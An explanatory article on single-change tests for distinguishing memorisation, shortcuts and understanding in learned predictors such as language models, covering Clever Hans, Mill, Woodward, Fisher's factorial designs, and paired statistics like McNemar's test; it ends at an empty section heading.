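# Single-change tests: telling memorisation from understanding in learned predictors

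## What a single-change test is, and what it is meant to tell apart

A single-change test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that should differ in only one factor. The model can be any learned predictor, meaning any program that has learned from examples how to map inputs to outputs, such as a language model that answers questions or a network that forecasts the weather. The test is meant to find out how the model arrives at its correct answers. It may have captured how the answer depends on the input, or it may have stored the answer or be responding to some pattern that usually accompanies it.

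A model is asked a school arithmetic question: "A school is taking 120 pupils on a trip, and each bus holds 40 pupils. How many buses does the school need?" The model correctly answers 3. This question is the *original item*. Changing 120 to 130 and leaving every other word the same gives the *changed item*. Its right answer is 4, because three buses hold only 120 pupils and the other ten need a fourth.

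A model that had stored the original question with its answer could well print 3 again. A model that divides the larger number by the smaller whenever a question asks "how many buses" would print 3.25. A model whose output follows the correct rule of dividing and then rounding up would print 4. With *p* pupils and *c* seats per bus, the true answer is ⌈*p*/*c*⌉ (the brackets mean "round up to a whole number"), while division alone gives *p*/*c*. The two formulas agree whenever *c* divides *p* exactly, so the original question cannot distinguish them.

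| How the model gets its answer | 120 pupils | 160 pupils | 130 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Divides the larger number by the smaller | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Divides and rounds up | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The test's ability to tell memorisation from understanding depends heavily on which change the tester picks. Changing 120 pupils to 160 exposes a model that has stored the answer, but a model that divides out of habit still passes. A wrong output also doesn't always identify its cause. For 130 pupils, a model that divides and drops the remainder would print 3, just as a model that had stored the answer would.

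### Why a high score leaves the question open

A modern predictor is in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are mostly stretches of text, and the right output is the next word or piece of a word. Training favours any setting of the numbers that lowers the error, whether that setting encodes a memorised list, a habit or a general rule.

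Developers then score the model on items they kept out of training. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on testing language software, point out that these held-out sets often carry the same biases as the training data, so the score can overstate how well a model will do in use. Suppose a publisher has written a thousand bus questions, and the numbers divide evenly in 970 of them. A random split gives the test set about the same proportion, so the division habit scores about 97%. Storage can do as well or better if the test questions, or close copies, have slipped into the training text, which researchers call contamination. The correct rule scores 100%. A developer who sees a score in the high nineties cannot tell which of the three produced it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the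 same complaint, and cites earlier experiments in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved accuracy by tens of percentage points.

*Memorisation* is getting an item right only because that item, or a near copy, was in the model's training data. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model without the item. A *shortcut* is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, as the words "how many buses" go with plain division in the publisher's book. *Understanding*, in the testable sense, means that the model's outputs depend on the input in the same way the correct answer does, including in cases that were not in its training data.

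These terms describe how a model handles particular items, so all of them can apply to a single model. It may have stored the answers to some famous puzzles, rely on a shortcut for word problems of a common form, and apply a general rule to the addition of two-digit numbers. Most results fall somewhere on a range from memorisation to understanding. If a model solves 90 of 100 original items and 70 of the changed ones, it failed the changed version of at least 20 items it had solved. The 70 successes could come from a general rule or from a shortcut that happened to still work after the change.

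### Mill's method and Clever Hans

The reasoning is much older than computing. John Stuart Mill gave it its standard form in 1843 and called it the method of difference. If an effect occurs in one case and not in another, and the two cases share every circumstance except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, then that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mill's example is a man in full health who dies when a bullet goes through his heart. He thought that nature seldom offers pairs so well matched, and that experimenters can make them, because they start from a state of affairs they know and introduce one definite thing. He also allowed for a remaining doubt: the effect may come from the means of making the change and not from the change itself. (The statistician R. A. Fisher later objected to the whole practice of changing factors one at a time.)

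The best-known early single-change test of a learner involved Hans, a horse in Berlin who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying only whether the questioner knew the answer. He alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or unwilling horse. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. For addition, Hans's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated the 31 tests knowing the sums, he got 29 right.

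Pfungst concluded from this that the horse depended on something in the people around him. To find out what, he fitted Hans with large blinders and varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so their discomfort could not explain the difference, and Mill's remaining doubt does not apply here. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could also control the horse's tapping by making the movement on purpose.

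The head movement was a shortcut in the strict sense because it accompanied the right answer whenever the questioner knew the answer, but otherwise had no connection with arithmetic. An earlier series of trials with smaller blinders shows how a badly designed change can mislead. Hans could sometimes peer round the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse didn't need visual signs at all.

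### What a grasp of the relation consists in

Why should answers to altered questions say more than answers to familiar ones? One account comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that to explain something is to be able to say what would have happened had things been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance *r* the strength of the field is

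*E* = λ / (2π ε₀ *r*),

where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The formula gives the field of the wire as it stands. From it one can also work out that doubling the charge would double the field, and that moving twice as far away would halve it. The law behind the formula covers a wire twisted into a circle or a coil as well. Other facts make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron, or which experimenter built it. Someone who has the relation knows both what the field depends on and what it does not.

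Woodward adds that, for explanation, the change must be an *intervention*, a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable and is uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. A predictor that had learned to forecast storms from barometer readings would score well on ordinary weather records but fail once someone moved the needle by hand. Woodward was writing about scientific explanation, not learned predictors. Applying his idea to them means treating a model's output on a changed input as its prediction of what would happen if that change were made.

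Many philosophers would object that correct dependence is still not understanding. The philosopher Ned Block made a related point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. English has finitely many words, so only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. After each remark it receives, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but the programmers supplied all the wit in its replies. The machine itself has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster". Block concluded that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation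 and still differ in intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it.

No single-change test could show that this machine relies on a stored list, because the programmers have entered the changed conversation along with the original. The example also contradicts one half of Pfungst's reasoning, since a long enough list could produce a correct answer to a question whose answer the questioner did not know. Pfungst had written that such an answer "could be the result of a rational process only".

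*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence is shown by its linguistic behaviour rather than by the nature of its inner processes. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), by contrast, applies a doubt similar to Block's to current systems. It treats a language model as a mapping from a text to probabilities for the next word, and what people call reasoning as the stability of that mapping under changes that should not matter. On this view, such stability shows that the mapping is regular but does not establish that the model is carrying out logical inference.

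Even if the objection is right, a failure still counts against the model. A model that prints 3 for 130 pupils is not following the relation on that item, and no richer notion of understanding would make that answer correct. A pass supports only the claim that the outputs track the true dependence over the range of changes tested. How strongly it counts against memorisation depends on how much the model could have stored. If Block's interrogator could choose from 1,000 sentences at each of ten turns, the list would need 10³⁰ branches, more than any real system holds. The bus question has far fewer versions, but with 1 to 999 pupils and 10 to 99 seats there are still 89,910, and a tester who draws from them at random will mostly draw ones that no textbook has printed. Shortcuts are harder to rule out this way because they need no stored list.

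### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

Single-change tests have two designs, corresponding to what we know matters about Woodward's wire and what we know does not. An *invariance test* makes a change that leaves the method of solution unchanged, so a model that has learned the relation should succeed as often as before. A *sensitivity test* changes the right answer or the right method, so repeating the old response is an error.

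Ribeiro and colleagues ran invariance and sensitivity tests on the same task, which was to decide whether two questions posted on the website Quora ask the same thing. For example, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" match. If England is replaced with Turkey in both questions, they still match, and a model that now labels them different has failed an invariance test. If England is replaced in only one, they no longer match, and a model that still labels them the same has failed a sensitivity test. The group tested BERT and RoBERTa, two then-current language models that were right on about 91% of ordinary items. The models failed in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases when a name was changed in both questions, and in 35.1% and 30.1% when names were changed in only one. They failed about three times as often when the answer should have changed as when it should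 have stayed the same, a difference that the 91% score did not show.

Changing a number can test either invariance or sensitivity. Going from 120 to 160 pupils changes the answer but not the method, so comparing success rates over many such pairs tests invariance. Checking whether the model changed its answer between the two versions tests sensitivity. Going from 120 to 130 also changes the method, because the result now has to be rounded up. If the number of seats is deleted, the right response is to say that the question has no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* treats failing to flag such questions as a separate fault from instability under harmless rewording.

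Neither design is enough alone. A program that labels every customer comment "neutral" will never change its label when someone swaps one city for another. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own method, a model that produced generic, template-like text would appear perfectly invariant while showing no sensitivity at all. In a parallel example from Woodward's paper, the sentence "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true through any change in the weather but becomes false when someone adds a coin that isn't a dime.

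A model that picks at random among "positive", "negative" and "neutral" has the opposite profile. It gives the changed item a different label two times in three, so it does rather well on any check that requires only that the output change, but it fails the invariance test equally often. A sensitivity test should require the output to change to the right answer, because weaker versions let the wrong models pass. For example, one of the checks by Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult to an airline passenger's message and required only that the model's rating not become more favourable, so the program that always says "neutral" passes that too.

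Newer models are more stable under some harmless changes. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tested eight of them with five kinds of irrelevant or distracting material, and found that the number of moral considerations they listed often changed but the content mostly did not. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant context to benchmark questions and found that overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, even though its measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models the paper tested without extended reasoning.

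## What one change can and cannot prove

A pass or a failure on a changed item seldom settles how a model got the original item right. The result shifts the odds between explanations by an amount that depends on how likely that result would be under each one.

### Weighing a pass and a failure

Suppose a model has answered an original item correctly, and a tester considers two hypotheses: the model has the rule, or it has memorised the item. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

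odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | rule) / P(result | memorised),

where P(result | rule) is the probability of the result if the model has the rule. Let the two hypotheses start level. Say that a model with the rule passes the changed item 95% of the time, since it sometimes slips, and that a memoriser passes 10% of the time by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the probability that the model has the rule rises from 50% to 9.5/10.5, about 90%.

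| Result and circumstances | How often a model with the rule gives it | How often a memoriser gives it | Probability of the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, changed item is new | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Pass, training text held near copies of the changed item | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Failure, sums are as easy as before | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Failure, change made the sums harder | 30% | 90% | 25% |

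Near copies in the training text mainly weaken the evidence from passes. If a memoriser can pass 60% of the time because its training text included a similar question, a pass raises the tester's confidence that the predictor understands from 50% to only 61%. Five passes in a row would raise it to about 91% if they were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because a worksheet that contains one near copy tends to contain several.

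A failure is also weaker evidence when the change makes the arithmetic harder. If the arithmetic is as easy as before, a failure nearly rules out the first hypothesis, that the model has learned the rule. But if a model that has learned the rule would still get the new sums wrong 30% of the time, that hypothesis has a 25% chance of being true after a failure.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A tester who initially gave the rule a 10% chance would raise that to 51% after a pass on a new item, and could reasonably ask for more evidence.

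Shortcuts add a third hypothesis to the calculation. Say the rule, memorisation and the habit of plain division each start with a probability of one third. The habit handles a change from 120 pupils to 160 as well as the rule does, so a pass lowers memorisation to 5% and raises the other two to 47.5% each. If the change is instead to 130 pupils, and the habit passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises the rule to 86%.

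All these percentages are assumptions until somebody measures them. The hardest to guess is how often a model with the rule fails after a change that should not matter. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) gives some idea. It altered prompts from three sets of test questions by making them polite, toxic or randomly disturbed. Random disturbance lowered accuracy in all seven models, by 6.87% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22.30% for Google's Gemini and 35.68% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, though one of the seven drops was not statistically significant. Random disturbance can damage a question as well as disguise it, so these drops are not a clean measure of fragility. They do show why a control is useful, meaning a second alteration that disturbs the text about as much but leaves the suspected factor alone. Mildly toxic wording lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 2.75%, which is less than random disturbance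 did. Without the random prompts, a tester could have blamed that loss on toxicity.

### Why "all else fixed" is hard in language

Suppose a tester wants to change only whether the numbers in the bus question appeared in the model's training data, and replaces 120 pupils and 40 seats with 12,347 pupils and 53 seats. There are now more digits, the division takes more steps, and the answer has to be rounded up to 233, whereas the original needed no rounding. The story is also implausible, because no school takes twelve thousand pupils on a trip. Each of these is a *confound*, a second factor that changes along with the intended one and could explain the test result. Critics have raised the same objection to the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic questions made from templates.

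The chance that the model has seen the text is linked to these other properties. Textbook writers like round numbers that divide evenly. Changing 120 to 160 keeps the division easy, but the new question may well appear in another textbook, so a pass is weaker evidence of understanding. Changing the numbers to 137 pupils and 43 seats makes a near copy unlikely, but it also adds a remainder and an awkward divisor, so a failure is weaker evidence of memorisation. Testing the model on the division alone partly solves this problem. If it gets 137 ÷ 43 right as often as 120 ÷ 40, the division is unlikely to explain failure on the bus question, and the tester can replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure.

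Some confounds never appear in the text. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied only the product's price in the prompt. They tested 40 grocery products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price. When they had the model fill in details that the prompt left open, it gave higher prices for the last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date, as the product's price rose. None of these details should change when an experimenter changes only the product's price.

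In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell steadily as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. In ordinary records, a price is evidence about the shop and its competitors, much as the reading on Woodward's barometer is evidence about the weather. The model's outputs were more consistent with someone observing a price than with someone setting it.

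Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. Gui and Toubia also found that when the prompt mentioned competing products, the model gave them more weight than a real shopper would. Telling the model how the experiment worked gave better results, and they report in a November 2025 revision that this helped in every model they tried, including reasoning models. This method is a problem for a test of memorisation, because telling the model that a question has been altered changes the prompt by more than one number.

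When the factor is a quality such as tone, testers often have a language model write the changed item. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this practice on reward models, programs that score a chatbot's responses and help to train it. When they told GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a text and change "nothing else", it nearly always corrected the typing errors too. To correct for this, they have the model rewrite its first rewrite, and they compare the two rewrites, so that both texts have had their errors removed.

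Suppose a reward model gives any text 4 points, plus 3 if it is positive and 2 if it has no typing errors. A positive text with errors scores 7. Rewriting it as negative also removes the errors, so the rewrite scores 6, which makes positive sentiment look worth only 1 point. Rewriting that text back to positive, still without errors, gives 9, and 9 − 6 gives the 3 points that positive sentiment is actually worth.

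The correction assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the target quality. Suppose instead that the reward model gives the 2 points for tidiness only to positive texts. The comparison then yields 9 − 4 = 5, the effect of sentiment in tidy texts. In the untidy original, the effect was 3. Both figures are correct, because the effect of sentiment now depends on whether the text is tidy.

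### Fisher's objection

The second assumption rules out an *interaction*, in which the effect of changing one factor depends on the state of another. R. A. Fisher attacked single-change experiments because of interactions. In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of Rothamsted, the English agricultural research station where Fisher worked, published advice on field trials that included the rule "only one question should be asked at a time". Fisher (1926) replied in the same journal, in *The arrangement of field experiments*, that this view was "wholly mistaken". He argued that a question about one factor often can't be answered until another is considered too.

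Fisher meant that a fertiliser may suit one variety of potato and do little for another, so we can't say whether it works without naming the variety. He recommended what is now called a *factorial design*, which tries every combination of the factors. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, says that Fisher could not at that time have pointed to one experiment successfully designed on his principles. Speed adds that factorial experiments have since spread through most of applied science and technology, and that Fisher's view on this question "has clearly won the day".

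The objection applies directly to tests for memorisation. Suppose a tester scores a model on a set of published questions in four versions, with these invented results:

| | Familiar numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | 95% | 92% |
| **New wording** | 93% | 60% |

Someone who makes only single changes sees the top row and the left column. New wording lowers the score by 2 points and new numbers lower it by 3. If the two losses added up, changing both would lower it by 5 points, to 90%. The actual loss is 35 points. One possible explanation is that the model could retrieve the stored solution from either the old wording or the old numbers. It had to work the problem out only when both were gone, and it succeeded 60% of the time. Both single-change tests would then have missed memorisation that accounted for more than a third of the model's score.

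The size of an interaction can depend on the scale, since a model at 95% has little room to rise and plenty to fall. The scale makes little difference here: if the tester assumes the two changes multiply the odds of success instead of subtracting points, the forecast for the fourth cell is 89%, still far above the observed 60%. But the table alone does not prove that recall is the cause. Two changes that are harmless separately might together make a question confusing. To rule that out, the tester would need to repeat the test, with the same four versions, on questions the model had certainly not seen.

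Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF found an interaction of the opposite sign. They had planned eight production runs to compare a cheaper cage with the standard one. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to also vary the heat treatment and the shape of the outer ring in the same eight runs. The cage mattered little. On a relative scale, bearings with neither of the other two changes lasted 18, those with only the new ring shape 23, and those with only the new heat treatment 21. Adding the two gains to the baseline predicts 26 for bearings with both changes, but they lasted 106.

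Hellstrand's eight runs also illustrate the second half of Fisher's case, economy. In a factorial design, every measurement helps estimate the effect of every factor. If 400 questions are spread evenly over the four cells above, the tester can compare the 200 with new wording to the 200 with old wording, then use the same 400 to compare new numbers with old. If the two changes do not interact, three separate groups (the original, new wording only, new numbers only) would need about 600 questions to estimate both effects as precisely.

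The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Five on-off factors make 32 and ten make 1,024, so experimenters often test only a balanced selection. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five proposed improvements to the design and training of small language models this way. It trained 16 of the 32 combinations, each twice from different random starting points, and found that the largest gains mostly combined, while some smaller interactions appeared in both sets of runs.

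The saving has a price called *aliasing*: in the selected runs some effects become impossible to tell apart. Add a third factor to the invented example, new names for the people in the question, and suppose that names make no difference at all. A tester runs four of the eight combinations:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything familiar | 95% |
| New wording and new names | 93% |
| New numbers and new names | 92% |
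| New wording and new numbers, old names | 60% |

The selection looks balanced because each change appears in two of the four versions. The versions with new names average 92.5% and the others 77.5%. The interaction between wording and numbers causes this entire 15-point difference, although it looks like an effect of the new names.

Ordinary text has the same defect, though nobody designed it that way. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes language as "highly aliased" because features of a text tend to occur together. A machine-written article with factual errors may also be inflammatory, and readers could be reacting to either. The paper proposes to define a feature's effect as its average over all possible variations of the rest of the text. In the four-cell example above, new numbers lead to a loss of 3 points under familiar wording and 33 under new wording, so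 their average effect is a loss of 18. Such an average is only as good as the collection of surrounding texts used to calculate it, as the paper acknowledges. A tester looking for memorisation may also care more about the 33-point loss under new wording than about the average.

### How much of the space single changes reach

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show the limits of changing one input at a time. It concerns mathematical models such as those regulators use, whose builders often check them by moving one input at a time away from its most likely value. If each of *k* inputs is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a *k*-dimensional cube, with the standard case at its centre. Moving a single input as far as possible, by ½, reaches the middle of a face, never a corner, so every point the method can reach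 lies within the largest ball that fits in the cube.

For an even number of inputs, that ball fills a share

(π/4)^(*k*/2) / (*k*/2)!

of the cube. With two inputs the share is π/4, about 79%. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, put it at about half for three inputs and 0.25% for ten. Even these figures flatter the method, as they point out, because single changes reach only a cross of lines inside the ball. An article by Saltelli, UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs, which a modeller moving one input at a time would never find.

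The geometry shows which regions have not been tested, but not that anything different happens there. If the output is a sum of separate contributions from each input, single changes reveal everything, however small the ball, and Saltelli and colleagues accept the method for a model proved to be linear. A few hundred points scattered through ten dimensions also leave most of the cube empty, though they have some chance of landing near a corner. The geometric argument therefore strengthens Fisher's objection where interactions are likely, and has little force elsewhere. In language tests, most factors are either on or off, so counting combinations is more natural than measuring volume. With ten such factors, the original and its ten single changes make up 11 of the 1,024 combinations, about 1%.

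Many pairs are better than one because each starts from a different place. Saltelli and colleagues class some methods that repeat single steps from many starting points as "global". A benchmark with a thousand original items resembles such a method, but only if the originals differ in the factors that matter. If all thousand are published questions with nothing changed, every pair starts in the cell with familiar wording and familiar numbers, and no pair reaches the 60% cell. The tester could fix this with little extra work by starting half of the pairs from reworded questions.

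### The case for single changes

Factorial designs are more efficient and more revealing, but researchers keep changing one thing at a time, and Saltelli and colleagues list several reasons why. When only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input. Modellers trust the standard case and don't want to stray far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once. They also give a less respectable reason: moving everything together may reveal an embarrassingly wide range of results.

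A model's failure is easier to attribute when the tester has changed only one thing. If a model fails after a tester has altered the names, the numbers, the order of the sentences and the final question, the tester needs further runs to find out which alterations mattered. A single change is also easy to check by hand. A reader can see at a glance whether 130 pupils need four buses, but an item with six alterations may have become ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

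Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, studied when changing one factor at a time finds better settings than testing a balanced selection of combinations, as in Fisher's tradition. They simulated both methods using data from 27 published engineering experiments that covered every combination of settings, with 66 measured outcomes in total. The one-factor method was adaptive, meaning it kept each change that improved the result and undid the rest.

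The adaptive method tended to gain more than the balanced selection when random error was less than a quarter of the factors' effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of them. In one case, the aim was to reduce porosity in sprayed alumina coatings. With no random error, the adaptive method achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, and the balanced selection about 75%. When random error was as large as the effects, the adaptive method's average fell to 52%, while the balanced selection's fell much less.

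Surprisingly, strong interactions favour the adaptive search, which cannot measure them. Frey and colleagues suggest that it exploits interactions without resolving them because each step builds on the changes it has kept. Their result is about finding good settings, and none of their experiments had more than six factors. They say that the balanced selection estimates effects more precisely. With seven factors and eight runs, its estimates have a quarter of the variance of those from the adaptive search. A researcher who wants to know how much of a model's score depends on memorised wording needs a precise estimate, so the result does not generally justify testing one change at a time.

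A tester looking for failures can keep each change that lowers the score and make the next change on top of it. In an invented example, new wording lowers the score from 95% to 93%, and adding new numbers lowers it to 60%. Each step changes only one factor, so the tester knows after three measurements which change caused the large drop. With ten factors, the same search takes 11 measurements instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. But it can miss a failure. If the new wording had been clearer and raised the score to 96%, the tester would have gone back to the old wording and never tried the new wording and new numbers together.

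### Many rules fit one pair

Even a clean change with no interactions may not show which rule a model follows, because different rules can agree on both members of a pair. For example, a model could work out how many buses a trip needs by dividing the number of pupils by the seats per bus and adding a bus if at least *k* pupils are left over. The correct rule has *k* = 1. With 120 pupils and 40 seats per bus, nobody is left over, so every rule of this form gives 3. With 130 pupils, ten are left over, so all ten rules from *k* = 1 to *k* = 10 give 4. A model that followed the rule with *k* = 10 would pass the pair but leave nine pupils without a seat on a trip for 129. Changing 120 to 121 instead would separate the correct rule from the other nine.

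Passing a test that changes the number of pupils from 120 to 130 does not distinguish the correct rule from one that divides by 40 regardless of how many seats the question gives each bus. Distinguishing those two rules requires changing the number of seats. In general, adding any nonzero multiple of (*p* − 120)(*p* − 130) to the correct formula for *p* pupils gives another formula that has the same output at 120 and 130 but differs almost everywhere else. Most of these formulas are too contrived for training to produce, which is a reason to give them low prior odds. But when two rules predict the same output, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a pass does not change the odds between them.

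A pass therefore supports a rule only over the range the tester sampled. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 bus questions drawn at random from those with 1 to 999 pupils and 10 to 99 seats. A model that failed on 1% of such questions would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time, so the true failure rate in that range is probably lower. The result doesn't show whether the model can handle a trip with two sizes of bus. The test can also miss a narrow fault inside the range. A model that failed whenever the number of pupils was a multiple of 100 would fail on about 0.9% of the questions, and would still get all 300 right about 7% of the time. A tester who suspected that fault could check for it with one question about 300 pupils.

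## How to measure the difference between paired items

Most single-change tests use hundreds of pairs and report two success rates, one for the original items and one for the changed items. Chance alone will usually make the two rates differ a little, so the tester has to work out how large a gap chance could produce. Take an invented test in which a model answers 200 original items and their 200 changed versions:

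| | Changed item right | Changed item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 174 out of 200 (87%) to 160 out of 200 (80%).

### McNemar's test

In 166 of the pairs the model got both members right or both wrong, and these pairs favour neither version. The whole drop comes from the other 34, because (24 − 10)/200 is 7 percentage points. If the change had no effect on the success rate, each of these 34 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. Thirty-four tosses give 17 heads on average, with a variance of 34 × ½ × ½ = 8.5. The model lost 24, so the squared distance from the average, divided by the variance, is

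(24 − 17)² / 8.5 = 5.8.

With *b* pairs in which only the original is right and *c* in which only the changed item is right, the same calculation simplifies to

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which here is 14²/34. Quinn McNemar introduced this test in 1947. If the change made no difference, a value of 5.8 or more would occur about 2% of the time, so the *p*-value is about 0.02.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few pairs disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which nine of 20 pairs disagree, eight in one direction and one in the other. The formula gives a *p*-value of 0.02, but an exact calculation that treats the nine disagreements as fair coin tosses gives 0.04. For the 200 pairs above, both methods give about 0.02. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual approximate error bars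 for fewer than a few hundred items, and offers a Bayesian calculation that uses the same four counts.

McNemar's test compares success rates, so it can miss changes that cancel out. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) used it to compare models with reasoning switched on and off. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, 15 prompts went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The test detected no difference, although 30 results had changed. Contrast consistency is a measure for changes that should alter the answer. It is the share of pairs with both members right, which is 75% in the table above.

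### Why pairing helps

A tester who treated the two columns of answers as unrelated samples would get a *p*-value of about 0.06 from the same data, and by the usual 5% standard would report no significant drop. The two analyses differ by a covariance term. Let *O* be 1 if the original is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *C* be the same for the changed item. Then

Var(*O* − *C*) = Var(*O*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*O*, *C*).

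The covariance measures how far success on one member of a pair goes with success on the other. If the two were unrelated, the model would get both right in 0.87 × 0.80 = 69.6% of pairs. It got both right in 75%, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.696 = 0.054. The variance of the difference is then 0.113 + 0.160 − 2 × 0.054 = 0.165, compared with 0.273 if the two are treated as unrelated.

Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated drop. It is 2.9 points with pairing and 3.7 without. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points with pairing, and from −0.2 to 14.2 without. Unrelated samples would need about 330 items of each kind to be as precise as the 200 pairs.

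Pairing makes the measured difference more precise because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, and subtracting one result from the other cancels that shared difficulty. Miller (2024) makes this argument in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for two models that answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". The same algebra applies to one model that answers two versions of each question.

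The covariance can also be negative. If the change turns the right answer from yes to no, a model that always outputs yes gets exactly one member of each pair right. The correct standard error is then the paired one, which is larger than the unpaired one.

### Fifty versions of one template

The coin-toss argument assumes that the pairs are independent. They are not if the tester made many of them from one template, a question with slots for names and numbers, because a model that misreads the story in one version will probably misread it in the others.

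The effect can be large. If the 200 pairs came from 40 templates with five versions each, all 24 losses could come from five templates and all ten gains from two others. Only seven templates would then have changed, five for the worse and two for the better, and seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. The standard error would rise from 2.9 points to 6.3 when calculated by template.

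Miller gives a formula for *clustered* standard errors, which adds the covariances between questions in the same group. He applied it to results from Anthropic's models. MGSM has 2,500 items, made up of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages each. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

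Resampling by template gives a similar correction without a formula. In the example, a program draws at random from the 40 templates 40 times, allowing repeats, and keeps all five pairs from each draw. It calculates the drop in accuracy and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing single pairs instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

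A third method builds the grouping into a statistical model. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that the predictor gets version *j* of question *i* right. Then

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = α + β·changedᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ,

where "changed" is 1 for a changed item and 0 for an original. The term *u*ᵢ is a *random effect*, an amount by which question *i* is easier or harder than average, and the statistical model assumes that these amounts follow a bell curve. The number of interest is β, because the change multiplies the odds of success on a given question by *e*^β. For the 200 pairs, with each pair as its own question, the estimate of *e*^β is 10/24, or 0.42. A question that the predictor solves 90% of the time, at odds of 9 to 1, would fall to odds of 3.75 to 1, or 79%.

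This formula lets difficulty vary between questions but assumes that the change has the same effect on the odds for every question. That assumption is false in the example with seven moving templates, where the tester would need another random effect to let the size of the change's effect vary. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-analysed GSM-Symbolic in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, combining the simpler formula with 2,000 resamples of whole templates. Resampling keeps each template's results together, so effects that differ between templates still widen the interval. They switched to resampling after the standard calculation failed for some models, and found that the two methods disagreed about significance in several cases.

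Adding more versions of the same templates reduces the error only up to a point. If a tester can run 200 pairs, one pair from each of 200 templates will usually give a more precise estimate than five pairs from each of 40 templates.

### The unchanged rerun

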